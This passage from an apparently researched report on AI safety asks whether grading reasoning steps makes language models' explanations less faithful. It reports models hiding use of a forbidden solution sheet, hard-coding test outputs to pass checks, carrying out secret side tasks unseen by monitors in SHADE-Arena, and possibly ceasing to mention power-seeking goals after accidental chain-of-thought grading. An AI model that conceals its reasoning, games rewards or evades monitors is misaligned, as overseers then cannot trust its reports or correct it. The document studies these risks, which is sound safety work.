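In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) saw padding appear during training. They used a method they call FaithRL to train small reasoning models to answer questions from a supplied document. A process reward model (PRM) checked whether the document supported each sentence of the trace. This check measured faithfulness to the document, not whether the trace showed how the model reached its answer.

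FaithRL also checked the answer, and if it was wrong, every sentence in the trace received −1. If the answer was right, each supported sentence received 1 and each unsupported one −1, before any penalties. A supported sentence that only restated something could therefore receive as much as the sentence that established the answer.

One question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model wrote many times, in slightly different words, that Ringo Lam directed *Wild City* and Henri Colpi directed *Codine*, often adding that this "aligns with" the information provided. It also wrote that Lam was born in 1955 and that Colpi was active from 1921 to 2006, which are actually the years of his birth and death. It never compared the two birth years in its reasoning.

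To discourage this, Nie and colleagues added an "information gain penalty". For each sentence, a separate model finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the PRM has approved the new sentence, it counts as redundant, and its reward drops by 0.2 for each time the trace has returned to that earlier sentence. The first restatement earns 0.8, the second earns 0.6, and the fifth and any later ones earn nothing. Another penalty covers repeated strings of words.

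The redundancy penalty was triggered 10% to 16% of the time, depending on the model. Removing it from the training of one 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered average answer accuracy only from 62.3 to 61.1, while removing the penalty for repeated strings lowered it to 54.7. Paraphrases hurt accuracy less than loops of repeated words did, so an answer check does little to discourage them.

The padding may also have causes other than step rewards. When Nie and colleagues rewarded the same model only for its answers, it used about 1,027 tokens per sample, compared with 337 under FaithRL with all its penalties. Cheng and colleagues also found that long, repetitive solutions could pass the answer check, and that rewarding them could ruin a training run within five updates.

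### Why a perfect checker would not be enough

More accurate PRMs would catch more wrong steps. A PRM that never misjudged correctness would reject the impossible requirement on *x* and the elaborate but flawed AIME solutions. It would still accept filler such as "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and repetition such as the twentieth sentence naming the director of *Codine*, because neither contains anything false.

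A grader could require progress as well as correctness, for instance by counting neutral steps as bad, since they can be correct but make no progress. How neutral steps were counted hardly mattered when OpenAI's PRM only picked among finished solutions. It could matter much more in training, because a model can learn to keep adding neutral steps as long as they increase its reward.

Progress toward the answer is harder to judge than repetition. The penalty in FaithRL catches a sentence that resembles an earlier one, but not a new, irrelevant fact. For example, the trace about *Wild City* mentions that Lam won his first Hong Kong Film Award for *City on Fire*, which is new to the trace but irrelevant to who was born first.

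Even a step scorer that measured progress well would score only the written argument. It could give a low score to a filler sentence that shaped the rest of the trace, and it would still pass the copying model's derivation.

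## Does rewarding good explanations make them less faithful?

If training rewards faithful and unfaithful traces equally, it does not push a model towards either. It makes traces less faithful only if it rewards the unfaithful ones more.

Some experiments suggest that rewarding good explanations can make them less faithful. Reward models tend to give lower scores to responses that disclose using a forbidden shortcut, and in one test involving gender stereotypes, training on a reward model's scores raised the share of unfaithful explanations by about half. Training on another reward model's scores produced no such rise in the same test. Both reward models scored whole responses. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on scores for individual steps and then checked whether it still mentions what influenced its answers.

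### When the reward favours silence

Rewarding good explanations pushes a model toward unfaithful ones only when the process it actually uses earns reward through the answer and an honest account of that process scores lower than a tidier one.

Suppose a prompt contains a solution sheet and forbids the model to use it. The model gets 56% of the problems right without the sheet and 75% with it. A right answer earns one point, and the grader takes off half a point if the trace admits to using the sheet. (The accuracies are close to those of a real model, but the deduction is invented.)

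| What the model does | Points for answers | Deduction | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys and ignores the sheet | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Uses the sheet and admits it | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Uses the sheet silently | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The deduction was supposed to discourage use of the sheet, but the grader sees only the text, so it penalizes only admitted use. If the grader could also detect silent use and deduct half a point for it, silent use would earn 0.25 and obeying would be the best strategy.

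Write $a_0$ for the accuracy without the sheet, $a_1$ for the accuracy with it, and $c$ for the deduction. Then

$$\text{silent} - \text{obey} = a_1 - a_0, \qquad \text{silent} - \text{admit} = c$$

Silent use therefore earns the most whenever the sheet helps at all and admitting its use brings any deduction. The size of the deduction affects only which of the two honest strategies earns more. With a deduction of 0.1, admitting earns 0.65, which is more than obeying earns, but obeying earns more once the deduction exceeds 0.19.

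With no deduction, silent use and admitted use both earn 0.75. The reward still encourages the model to use the sheet, but whether the model says so will depend largely on how it wrote before training. That also matters when there is a deduction, because training can only discourage text that the model sometimes writes, so the deduction has no effect on a model that never mentions the sheet.

### A forbidden solution sheet

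Ferreira and colleagues built a test much like this example, which they call Math Book. The model gets a multiple-choice algebra problem and a "book" of three problems and two solutions. One solution is for the problem it has to solve, and the prompt tells it not to use the solutions. To see how much the model relies on that solution, the researchers replace it with the solution to an unrelated problem and compare the model's accuracy with and without the swap.

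Their other test, BiasQA, is the pronoun task described earlier, where the cue is the profession.

They mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and repeated the work with a 3-billion-parameter version. The scores came from two Skywork reward models, a 27-billion-parameter one built on Google's Gemma and an 8-billion-parameter one built on Llama. Unlike the Skywork PRM in the previous section, these give a single score to the whole response. The researchers used a larger Llama model to label whether each response acknowledged the cue. Its labels matched their own on 95% of a sample from Math Book, but only 79% of one from BiasQA.

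Ferreira and colleagues first tested whether admitting to using the solutions lowered a response's score. They had a larger model write three responses to each of 200 problems: a wrong one, a right one that mentioned using the solutions, and a right one that did not. The Gemma-based reward model scored both kinds of right answer above the wrong ones, but it scored the right answers lower when they mentioned the solutions. When the researchers dropped the instruction not to use the solutions, right answers scored highly whether or not they mentioned the solutions.

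So a real reward model made the same kind of deduction as in the worked example, at least when the prompt forbade the shortcut. Penalizing a response that admitted breaking the instructions was reasonable, but the reward model could not penalize the same breach when the response left it out.

### Choosing the best of sixteen

The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-N, with sixteen responses to choose from. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B and the Gemma-based reward model:

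| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Math Book:** right answers, solution present | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Right answers, solution removed | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Difference | 18.8 points | 15.0 points |
| Acknowledgement rate, solution present | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| **BiasQA:** stereotyped answers, profession present | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Stereotyped answers, profession removed | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Difference | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |
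| Acknowledgement rate, profession present | 23.3% | 30.3% |

Ferreira and colleagues point to the Math Book accuracy, which rose by 18 points while acknowledgement fell. But accuracy rose by 22 points when the solution was not available to copy, so most of the improvement probably came from picking better mathematics. The effect of having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0.

The gap may have narrowed partly because accuracy cannot go far above 93.6%. Among problems the model would otherwise miss, the share it got right with the solution rose from about 43% (18.8 out of 43.6) to about 70% (15.0 out of 21.4). For the 3-billion-parameter model, which had more room to improve, the gap widened from 11.8 to 17.5 points. The Math Book results therefore don't clearly show whether selection increased reliance on the solution.

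The paper also reports that the share of unfaithful explanations rose steadily as the reward model had more responses to choose from. This rise is hard to interpret because the paper compares the best of several responses written with the cue to a single random response written without it. Picking the best of sixteen makes right answers more common even if the model ignores the solution, so the share would probably rise anyway.

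The result on BiasQA is clearer. Selection by the reward model raised the share of stereotyped answers by almost 16 points when the profession was present, but hardly changed it when the profession was removed. The reward model therefore favoured responses in which the profession had influenced the pronoun, despite an instruction in the prompt not to rely on stereotypes.

Acknowledgement also rose, by 7 points, so the chosen responses did not become less open about stereotypes overall. However, their reliance on the profession rose by more.

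### Training on the scores

The researchers also used the scores for preference training, which teaches a model to favour high-scoring responses over low-scoring ones. They then counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the right or stereotyped answer with the cue, changed its answer when the cue was removed, and did not acknowledge the cue.

| Unfaithful explanations | Math Book, single response | Math Book, majority of 16 | BiasQA, single response | BiasQA, majority of 16 |
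|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Trained with Llama-based reward model | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| Trained with Gemma-based reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |

The Gemma-based reward model made BiasQA explanations clearly less faithful. The Llama-based one left them about the same on single responses and made them somewhat more faithful when the researchers took the majority answer. In Math Book, both reward models made unfaithful explanations more common, but only slightly for single responses.

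The absolute rates of unfaithfulness are probably too high, because changing a word in a prompt can change an answer arbitrarily. Before training, 13.7% of the BiasQA explanations counted as unfaithful, but including the profession in the sentence raised the share of stereotyped answers by only 4.8 points. For both figures to hold, at least about 9% of the sentences must have shown the opposite effect, with the model giving the stereotyped answer only after the profession was removed. Much of the 13.7% could therefore be noise.

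The effect of the profession also grew, from 4.8 points to 17.6, so noise does not explain the rise with the Gemma-based reward model. Stereotyped answers rose from 60.3% to 65.9% with the profession present and fell from 55.6% to 48.4% without it, and the fall accounts for slightly more of the growth.

If the model were learning to hide its use of the cue, acknowledgement should have fallen most where unfaithful explanations rose most, but it did not. In BiasQA, the acknowledgement rate barely moved with the Gemma-based reward model, from 26.3% to 25.8%. With the Llama-based one, it fell to 15.1%, but the rate of unfaithful explanations stayed flat. Even that fall may not reflect concealment, because the judge also found fewer "acknowledgements" in responses to sentences that mentioned no profession. In Math Book, acknowledgement rose slightly, from 1.6% to about 4%.

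Unfaithful explanations therefore seem to have increased mainly because the cue determined more of the model's answers, and to a lesser extent because the model mentioned the cue less often.

In one Math Book problem, Roy takes five tablets, one every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long this takes. Without the solution in its prompt, the original model multiplied 5 by 15 and answered 75 minutes. With the solution, it placed the first tablet at 0 minutes and the fifth at 60, and correctly answered 60. The solution lists the same times, but the trace doesn't refer to the solution, and a step grader would find little wrong with the trace.

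After preference training with an ordinary reward model, the model added up 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 to get 150 minutes. Because 150 was not an option, it took the answer "from given data" instead. That trace also reaches 60, but a step grader would probably reject the sum. A reward model that scores the whole response can still give it a high score despite a bad step if the answer is right.

### Less faithful than what?

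Showing that grading explanations makes them less faithful requires comparing a model trained with a reward model to one trained on answers alone. Comparing the model with itself before training is not enough, because training on answers alone could reduce faithfulness at least as much.

Ferreira and colleagues did not make that comparison. Their reward models scored the answer and the explanation together. In Math Book, a program that checked only the answers would also have favoured responses that used the solution.

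The acknowledgement figures cannot settle the matter either. In a test of 254 problems, a fall from 2.7% to 1.7% means about seven acknowledgements instead of four, and repeated runs varied by about as much. The reward model also had few admissions to reject. If 2.7% of responses mention the solution, the share of problems with at least one such response among sixteen is at most about

$$1 - 0.973^{16} \approx 0.35$$

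For the other two-thirds or so, every response was already silent.

Answer checks can reward a hidden shortcut. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained models to repair faulty code and rewarded them for passing tests that were visible in the prompt. A model can pass such tests by hard-coding the expected outputs while its trace describes a genuine search for the bug. They write that standard reinforcement learning can raise the reward while leaving such shortcuts under-reported in the trace, even though nobody grades the trace.

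Pan and colleagues describe a similar finding by Chen and colleagues, who ran the hint tests discussed earlier. Reinforcement learning on outcomes made a model exploit a misleading signal more often but did not make it more likely to mention the signal. This matches the case with no deduction in the worked example, where the reward encourages using the sheet but not admitting it.

### Two responses with the same answer

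Holding the answer fixed isolates the explanation better. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans took questions where a cue had changed a reasoning model's answer. They reran the model ten times on each question, looking for two responses with the same answer, one that described the cue's influence and one that didn't. Checking only the answer would give both responses the same reward.

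The researchers did not have access to the reward models that companies use, so they asked GPT-4o to rate each response from 0 to 10 on how well it followed the user's instructions. GPT-4o usually rated the unfaithful response higher. In the paper's text, the unfaithful response's win rate is 63% for Gemini's reasoning model and 71% for Qwen's. The paper's breakdown by type of cue gives higher figures, from 65% to 100%, with wide margins of error. An overall rate can't be lower than the rate for every type of cue, so the two sets of figures must be calculated differently, perhaps in how they count ties.

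In one example, a Stanford professor favours Hohokam, the wrong answer to a question about the temple-mound builders. The faithful response says that the Mississippian culture seems to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. The unfaithful response says only that the Hohokam are associated with temple mounds. GPT-4o gave the faithful response a score of 0 and the unfaithful one a 9.

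A low rating for the faithful response is understandable, because it argues for one answer and then gives another. Chua and Evans add that a reward model has no information that the cue switched the answer, so it may score an honest description of the cue's influence as a hallucination. More generally, a response that honestly reports a bad reason usually makes a bad argument, so grading for good arguments will lower its score.

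Two of the four types of cue came with an instruction not to be biased, so admitting the cue's influence also meant admitting to disobeying that instruction, as in Math Book. But GPT-4o also favoured the unfaithful responses when the cue was the professor's opinion, which came with no such instruction.

Length may explain part of the preference. Always choosing the shorter response would have picked the unfaithful one 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. A length penalty could therefore favor unfaithful responses, as a grader who dislikes admissions would. But this depends on the model and the cue, since Chen and colleagues found that traces omitting a hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

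Chua and Evans offer these ratings as a possible reason why DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base. They did not train any model on the ratings. R1's rewards came mostly from rules that checked its answers, whereas developers usually train chat models with reward models that score the whole response. Chua and Evans also suggest that answer-based rewards might encourage openness, because writing a consideration down helps a model weigh it.

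The two DeepSeek models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cause. The paper also reports results for a version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's traces. This version described the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the original Llama almost never did. Imitation was enough to produce most of R1's rate, so the difference may come largely from the kind of text a model has learned to write.

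### From whole responses to steps

These results carry over to step grading in one respect, because a step grader also reads only the text and could easily penalize honesty. Under the 2023 labelling rules, "I should respect the professor's choice" would probably count as an unreasonable step. The copying model's honest version, "the answer key says 125", might also count as unreasonable because it contains no mathematical argument.

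However, step grading also makes a model more likely to be penalized when it doesn't mention what influenced its answer. The unfaithful response about the Hohokam rests on a false claim, which a careful step grader would catch. In mathematics, a complete derivation of a wrong answer must contain an invalid step, so a model that silently follows a wrong hint cannot satisfy a perfect step grader. A reward model that scores the whole response may miss the error or give more weight to the response's other qualities.

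This protection disappears if the cue is correct, because a valid derivation of the answer then exists, and knowing the answer can make that derivation much easier to write. Suppose a reward gives one point only if the answer is right and the step grader approves every line. The sheet in the worked example raises accuracy by 19 percentage points. If the model can write an acceptable derivation for half of those extra answers, and for all the ones it would have got right anyway, using the sheet silently earns an average of 0.56 + 0.095, or about 0.66. That is less than 0.75 but still more than it would earn by obeying.

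Step grading offers even less protection on questions of judgement, such as the pronouns in BiasQA or the choice between two job applicants, because the model can give whichever answer the cue suggests and still write acceptable steps leading to it.

The Ferreira results are also limited evidence about current systems, because Llama 3.1 8B is small and is not a reasoning model, and the preference training used one fixed batch of responses. Reinforcement learning keeps generating new responses and rewarding the best, so it has more chances to find whatever the grader overlooks.

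A stronger model would hardly need the solution sheet for school algebra, so it would have no incentive to use it, though the incentive could return on harder problems. Newer models also tend to start from a higher acknowledgement rate. In Young's tests, the average across twelve open-weight models was about 70%. A grader that marks down admissions would have far more of them to penalize there than in Math Book, where almost no response contained one even at the start. The small-model results could therefore understate the pressure on candour in larger models, but nobody can tell from the existing numbers.

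### Tests of step grading itself

Most studies of step grading measure whether the steps are correct. *Drop the Act* (2026) points out that this is separate from whether the model had already committed to its answer. Work on how training affects faithfulness is recent. At the end of 2025, *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) said that nobody had systematically compared how two common training methods, one based on reinforcement learning and the other on preferences, affect faithfulness.

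The most relevant direct test suggests the opposite. In *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) measured how often a correct answer changes when they break the logic of the trace. For example, if they change 20 − 8 in a trace to 20 + 8, a model that relies on its trace should answer 28 instead of 12. They were promoting their own training method, but they also report results for models trained with process supervision or a PRM.

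| Correct answers that change when the trace is broken | School word problems | Questions that combine several facts | Formal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 22.4% | 25.1% | 19.8% |
| Process supervision | 45.7% | 43.2% | 41.3% |
| Process reward model | 52.3% | 49.8% | 47.9% |

Accuracy was almost the same for all three kinds of training, so the models trained on steps did not score higher just because they were better at the tasks. This is evidence that step grading can make the answer depend more on the written reasoning.

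The test did not include any cues, so the result is not evidence that the models became more open about them. A model could depend heavily on its trace and still omit the hint that shaped it, as Claude did when it chose a value for the cosine to fit a suggested answer. Pan and colleagues describe work in which models trained to imitate R1 made the most active use of their traces but still did not acknowledge the real reasons for changing their answers.

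The measure also depends on planted errors. Kang and colleagues found that a model may notice such an error and correct it, which would look like ignoring the trace. Some of the rise that Akter and colleagues reported could have occurred because models trained on steps were less likely to correct errors, which would not make them more faithful in any useful sense.

*GRACE* (2026) also trains models with step rewards and reports better faithfulness, but it measures faithfulness to a source document. When the reward depended only on the task, the faithfulness score of its smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) fell from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one judge model and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. Adding a PRM trained to check each step against the document improved both task performance and faithfulness, and the pattern held for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

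Rewarding good explanations can improve a property the grader can check. The PRM in *GRACE* could compare each sentence with the document. A grader meant to reward faithfulness to the model's own computation has nothing equivalent to compare the trace with unless developers supply it.

Step grading can also determine which responses a model learns from. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses process supervision to discard training responses whose reasoning quality does not match their outcome, such as a right answer with poor reasoning. This should remove many lucky guesses. But if the copying model wrote "the answer key says 125", the filter would probably discard that response because it has a right answer and almost no reasoning, while it would keep the derivation that the model wrote to fit the key.

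## What happened when graders saw the reasoning by accident?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally let graders see reasoning traces during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found no clear damage to the models it released. Anthropic reportedly concluded that the exposure had made Claude Mythos Preview harder to monitor. These accidents are the closest thing to a large-scale test of how grading traces affects what models reveal in them, but the graders were not checking whether each step was valid.

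### Why OpenAI leaves traces ungraded

In 2023 OpenAI recommended process supervision partly because it rewards a chain of thought that people approve of. The company now has a policy against directly grading the chain of thought when it trains reasoning models. It reads traces during training and after release to look for misbehaviour, and a trace written to please a grader is less useful for that. OpenAI had found in earlier work that rewarding a model based on its trace can lead it to leave out incriminating thoughts while it continues to misbehave.

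The two positions can be reconciled because they concern different uses of a trace. The 2023 labellers were checking competition mathematics for errors, and a solution with fewer errors is better whatever else is true of it. A safety monitor needs the trace to include things that no grader would reward, such as a plan to cheat.

### OpenAI's disclosure

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported that the company had accidentally graded reasoning traces, against its own policy. A new automated system had found the graded traces in some of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The problem did not affect GPT-5.5.

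OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, which published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review describes the graders as language models that read transcripts and produced scores, which fed into the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of episodes (single attempts at a task during training). That figure may cover only part of the training, in which case the overall share is smaller.

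OpenAI first checked whether seeing the trace had changed the graders' scores. A grader that saw the trace agreed with one that did not about as often as two graders with slightly different instructions agreed when neither saw it.

The company also tracked a monitorability score based on tests it had introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

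Finally, it described experiments on how much grading it takes to change a trace. Various amounts of reinforcement learning failed to change properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments applied this pressure to more samples than the training of any of the released models had.

OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough grading would reduce monitorability, and it has kept the policy.

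### An effect too small to see

Redwood Research mostly agreed. It estimated that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying these models. It called the evidence moderately strong because a large effect had been plausible and the tests would have detected one.

OpenAI's comparison could have missed a weak effect. Redwood supposes that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree about 3% of the time even if neither sees the trace. If seeing the trace changed another 1% of scores, the comparison would probably not have detected it.

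Redwood's main example concerns a rare kind of statement. Suppose a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward in those episodes but nowhere else. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goals. The rest of its reasoning would look the same as before, so the monitorability score would not move. The share of all episodes involved would be

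$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

which is 1.5 in 100,000. (The review prints a figure ten times as high.)

Even such a small share of episodes could matter if the total was large enough, but OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive. Redwood suggests the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. At the corrected share, 150 million of those tokens would belong to episodes in which the model lost reward for mentioning its goals. If an episode averaged 10,000 tokens, a length chosen here only for illustration, that would be 15,000 episodes.

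Redwood argues that even this small share of the training could involve more reinforcement learning than almost any study of how quickly monitorability degrades. It based that comparison on a mistaken share ten times larger, so the argument is weaker than it appears, though it could still be right.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the effect of weak training pressure is proportional to its strength and to the number of episodes. If so, a million episodes in which the trace accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in reward (measured by standard deviation) would change the trace about as much as a hundred episodes in which it accounts for all the variation. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but notes that the teams doing such training probably know much more.

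OpenAI's experiments partly address the worry about scale, since most of them applied the pressure to more samples than the released models' training did. Redwood found them compelling for the properties they tested. But a model might need far less training to stop making a rare admission than to change how confident it sounds, so Redwood wants OpenAI to run versions of the experiments that target such admissions.

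Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident had suppressed statements of this kind. Even if it had, the traces would probably reveal an attempt by the model to do something damaging. The greater loss would be evidence about the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs might also learn to leave such statements out. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the power-seeking example unlikely, but could not share their reasons. Redwood thought the published evidence would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

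### Anthropic's repeated leaks

Anthropic's accidents involved a larger share of training. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office tasks, and a small set of science and technical problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the update gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

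Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes earlier cases. A separate error exposed reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6. These samples were concentrated near the end of training, where Redwood thinks exposure may have more influence on the finished model. Graders also had access to traces from Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear internally about whether it wanted to avoid this. By December 2025, Anthropic had added a paragraph to its published report on Opus 4.5 that described keeping traces from graders as an established practice.

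In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly having kept its traces out of the reward. OpenAI's disclosure came afterwards.

Anthropic revised its estimates in August. The right-hand column below shows the new ones, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The earlier figure for Opus 4.7 comes from a comment under Redwood's post.

| Model | Earlier figure | August estimate |
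|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Affected, no percentage | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Less than Opus 4.7 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | None | 2.7% |

The August column counts only exposed episodes that Anthropic then trained on, which may be why some numbers fell. Mowshowitz treats the numbers as lower bounds because Anthropic admits that it found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. The company now hides traces from graders by default and has added tripwires to catch leaks, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document. The investment platform Webull reports that the new controls are meant to bring exposure below 0.1% of episodes.

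Leaks that small are hard to find by hand. Redwood Research suggests that someone could have caught the 8% leak by reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received. The chance of seeing at least one exposed trace would have been

$$1 - 0.92^{100} > 0.999$$

The same check would detect a leak affecting 0.1% of episodes only about 10% of the time. Redwood also describes an automated test that could cover far more episodes. It changes the trace, leaves the rest of the episode alone, and checks whether the reward changes. This test would also better measure the pressure on the model, because a grader that sees a trace but ignores it puts no pressure on what the model writes.

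### Did the leaks change what Claude writes?

People disagreed about whether Anthropic's graders would have used the traces. A commenter on Redwood's post argued that reward code for an office task only needs to check whether the model completed it, so the reasoning would have made no difference. Another replied that a reward model's instructions may well include general rules of conduct, and that a grader might mark down a stated plan to cheat even if its only job was to judge whether the task was done. Anthropic's update partly supports the reply. It says the reasoning sometimes reached preference models, which are reward models trained on judgements of which response is better, and these could have reacted to almost anything in the text.

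The main sign of a change comes from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier Claude models succeeded about 0% of the time when they wrote long traces, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. On a similar test, which Anthropic thinks is closer to how its staff use the model, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

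In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the leak had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed the leak had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, but saw no evidence that the traces had become less faithful. Both findings can be true if they come from measuring different things. In SHADE-Arena, the model has instructions to keep a secret, so the test measures how well it can control its trace. A model could get better at that without leaving more out of its traces when it hasn't been asked to hide anything.

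The leak's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Mythos Preview was far more capable than earlier models, and a more capable model may be better at keeping secrets regardless of its training.

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 offer a comparison without such a large jump. Opus 4.8 had much less exposure, but its success at secret tasks and its results on monitorability tests did not differ significantly from Opus 4.7's, according to the comment that reported the 7.8% figure. The comment also reports that Opus 4.8 had less control over its traces than other recent Claude models, as one would expect if exposure teaches control. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it gives little support to the idea that a few percent of exposure has a large effect on monitorability.

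Accidental grading may not be the main pressure on Claude's traces. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from the transcripts of older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of those had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Claude models also sometimes reason in the visible answer, which graders are supposed to see, and habits learned there can carry over to the trace. Redwood Research's post guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that these other pressures explain more of the difference than accidental grading does.

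### Accidental exposure and deliberate step grading

Step grading would put much more pressure on the trace than these accidents did. Suppose seeing the trace changed 1% of the affected grader's scores in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, a change that OpenAI's comparison could have missed. The trace would then have changed the reward in 1.5 of every 10,000 episodes. With a process reward model used throughout training, the trace could affect the reward in all 10,000. OpenAI's failure to find damage is therefore weak evidence that a model could go through full training on step scores and stay as candid as before.

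Even if the exposure damaged Mythos Preview, that would not show that checking steps for validity trains a model to hide its reasoning. The exposed graders were scoring tasks such as office work and computer use, where a trace might state an intention that a grader would mark down. A step grader for mathematics would rarely see such a statement, though it might still reject an honest mention of an answer key. Training teaches a model to leave out honest statements only if they lower its score, and neither company's tests measured whether they do when a grader is checking validity.

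Redwood's point about rare statements applies more directly. A developer who trained on step scores could see a steady average on a monitorability test even if the model had stopped making one rare but important admission. Much of OpenAI's evidence consisted of such averages.

A developer who wants step feedback without grading the trace could let the model reason privately and grade only the steps of the solution it then writes out. This would follow the wording of OpenAI's policy. But Redwood Research notes that reinforcement learning on a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and thinks this may have affected monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading did. Grading only the solution would therefore reduce the pressure on the trace but not remove it.

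## When does grading steps improve the reasoning itself?

Grading steps improves a model's reasoning when the model needs its written steps to reach the answer. A wrong step then usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns to write better steps also reasons better. The case for process supervision is strongest in these situations, which include much of mathematics.

In training experiments, models write fewer wrong steps after step grading. But the experiments evaluate the text, or its agreement with a source document, so they do not show that the text matches the model's computation. Newer models also need written steps less, because they can solve harder problems without them.

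### Steps the model has to read back

A model can do only a limited amount of work each time it produces a token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the trace to a scratchpad. The model does the first part of a problem, writes down the result, and uses it as input for the next part.

Suppose a model has to multiply 4,738 by 6,295 and cannot do it in one go. It writes four partial products:

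- 4,738 × 5 = 23,690
- 4,738 × 90 = 426,420
- 4,738 × 200 = 947,600
- 4,738 × 6,000 = 28,428,000

It then adds the four partial products to get 29,825,710. The model can work out each one as it writes the line, but it has to read back all four to compute the sum.

If the model drops a zero in the second line and writes 42,642, the total comes to 29,441,932. A step grader rejects that line, and training makes the model less likely to write it. When the model writes 426,420 instead, the addition uses that number and gives a different total, so grading has changed the calculation by changing the text. The network has also become better at multiplying by 90, since the prompt doesn't contain the right number.

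Suppose someone asks the same model for the capital of Australia. It writes that the colonies formed a federation, that Sydney and Melbourne both wanted to be the capital, and that the country built Canberra as a compromise. If it gives the wrong year for the federation, training on a step grader's scores can correct the year. But the model would have answered Canberra either way, because it simply recalls the capital.

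Write $q$ for the chance that the steps are right, $a$ for the model's accuracy when they are right, and $b$ for its accuracy when they are wrong. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)b = b + q(a-b)$$

In the multiplication, $a$ might be 0.98 and $b$ close to 0. If they stay the same, raising $q$ from 0.7 to 0.9 increases accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. For the capital, $a$ and $b$ are both about 0.98, so better steps don't improve accuracy.

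The difference $a - b$ also determines how strongly an ordinary answer check encourages good steps. If $b$ is 0, the model can earn a reward only by getting the steps right, so the answer check already encourages good steps. Step grading then mainly speeds up learning, because the grader can point to the mistake, such as the missing zero.

Step grading helps more when the model's answer depends on its written reasoning but a bad argument can still reach the right answer by luck. On a yes-or-no question, flawed reasoning will be right about half the time, and a check of the answer alone will reward it. If a good step grader rejects those lucky solutions, the model learns reasoning that should also work on other questions.

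Even for long multiplication, the argument no longer holds if the model has access to an answer key. If the key listed 29,825,710, the model would not need its partial products to get the answer, but it could still write them, like the copying model.

### Fewer wrong steps in school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school word problems in several ways. For each version, people checked 200 solutions with the right answer, and the researchers calculated the share with at least one wrong step.

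The paper's abstract reports that this share fell from 14.0% to 3.4%, but the drop does not measure the effect of step feedback. The 14.0% comes from PaLM, an earlier and much larger model that was given only a few worked examples in its prompt. The 3.4% comes from a model that was first trained to imitate human solutions and then trained using a reward model based on final answers. With a reward model trained on step labels instead, the share was 3.8%.

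Versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model give a fairer comparison:

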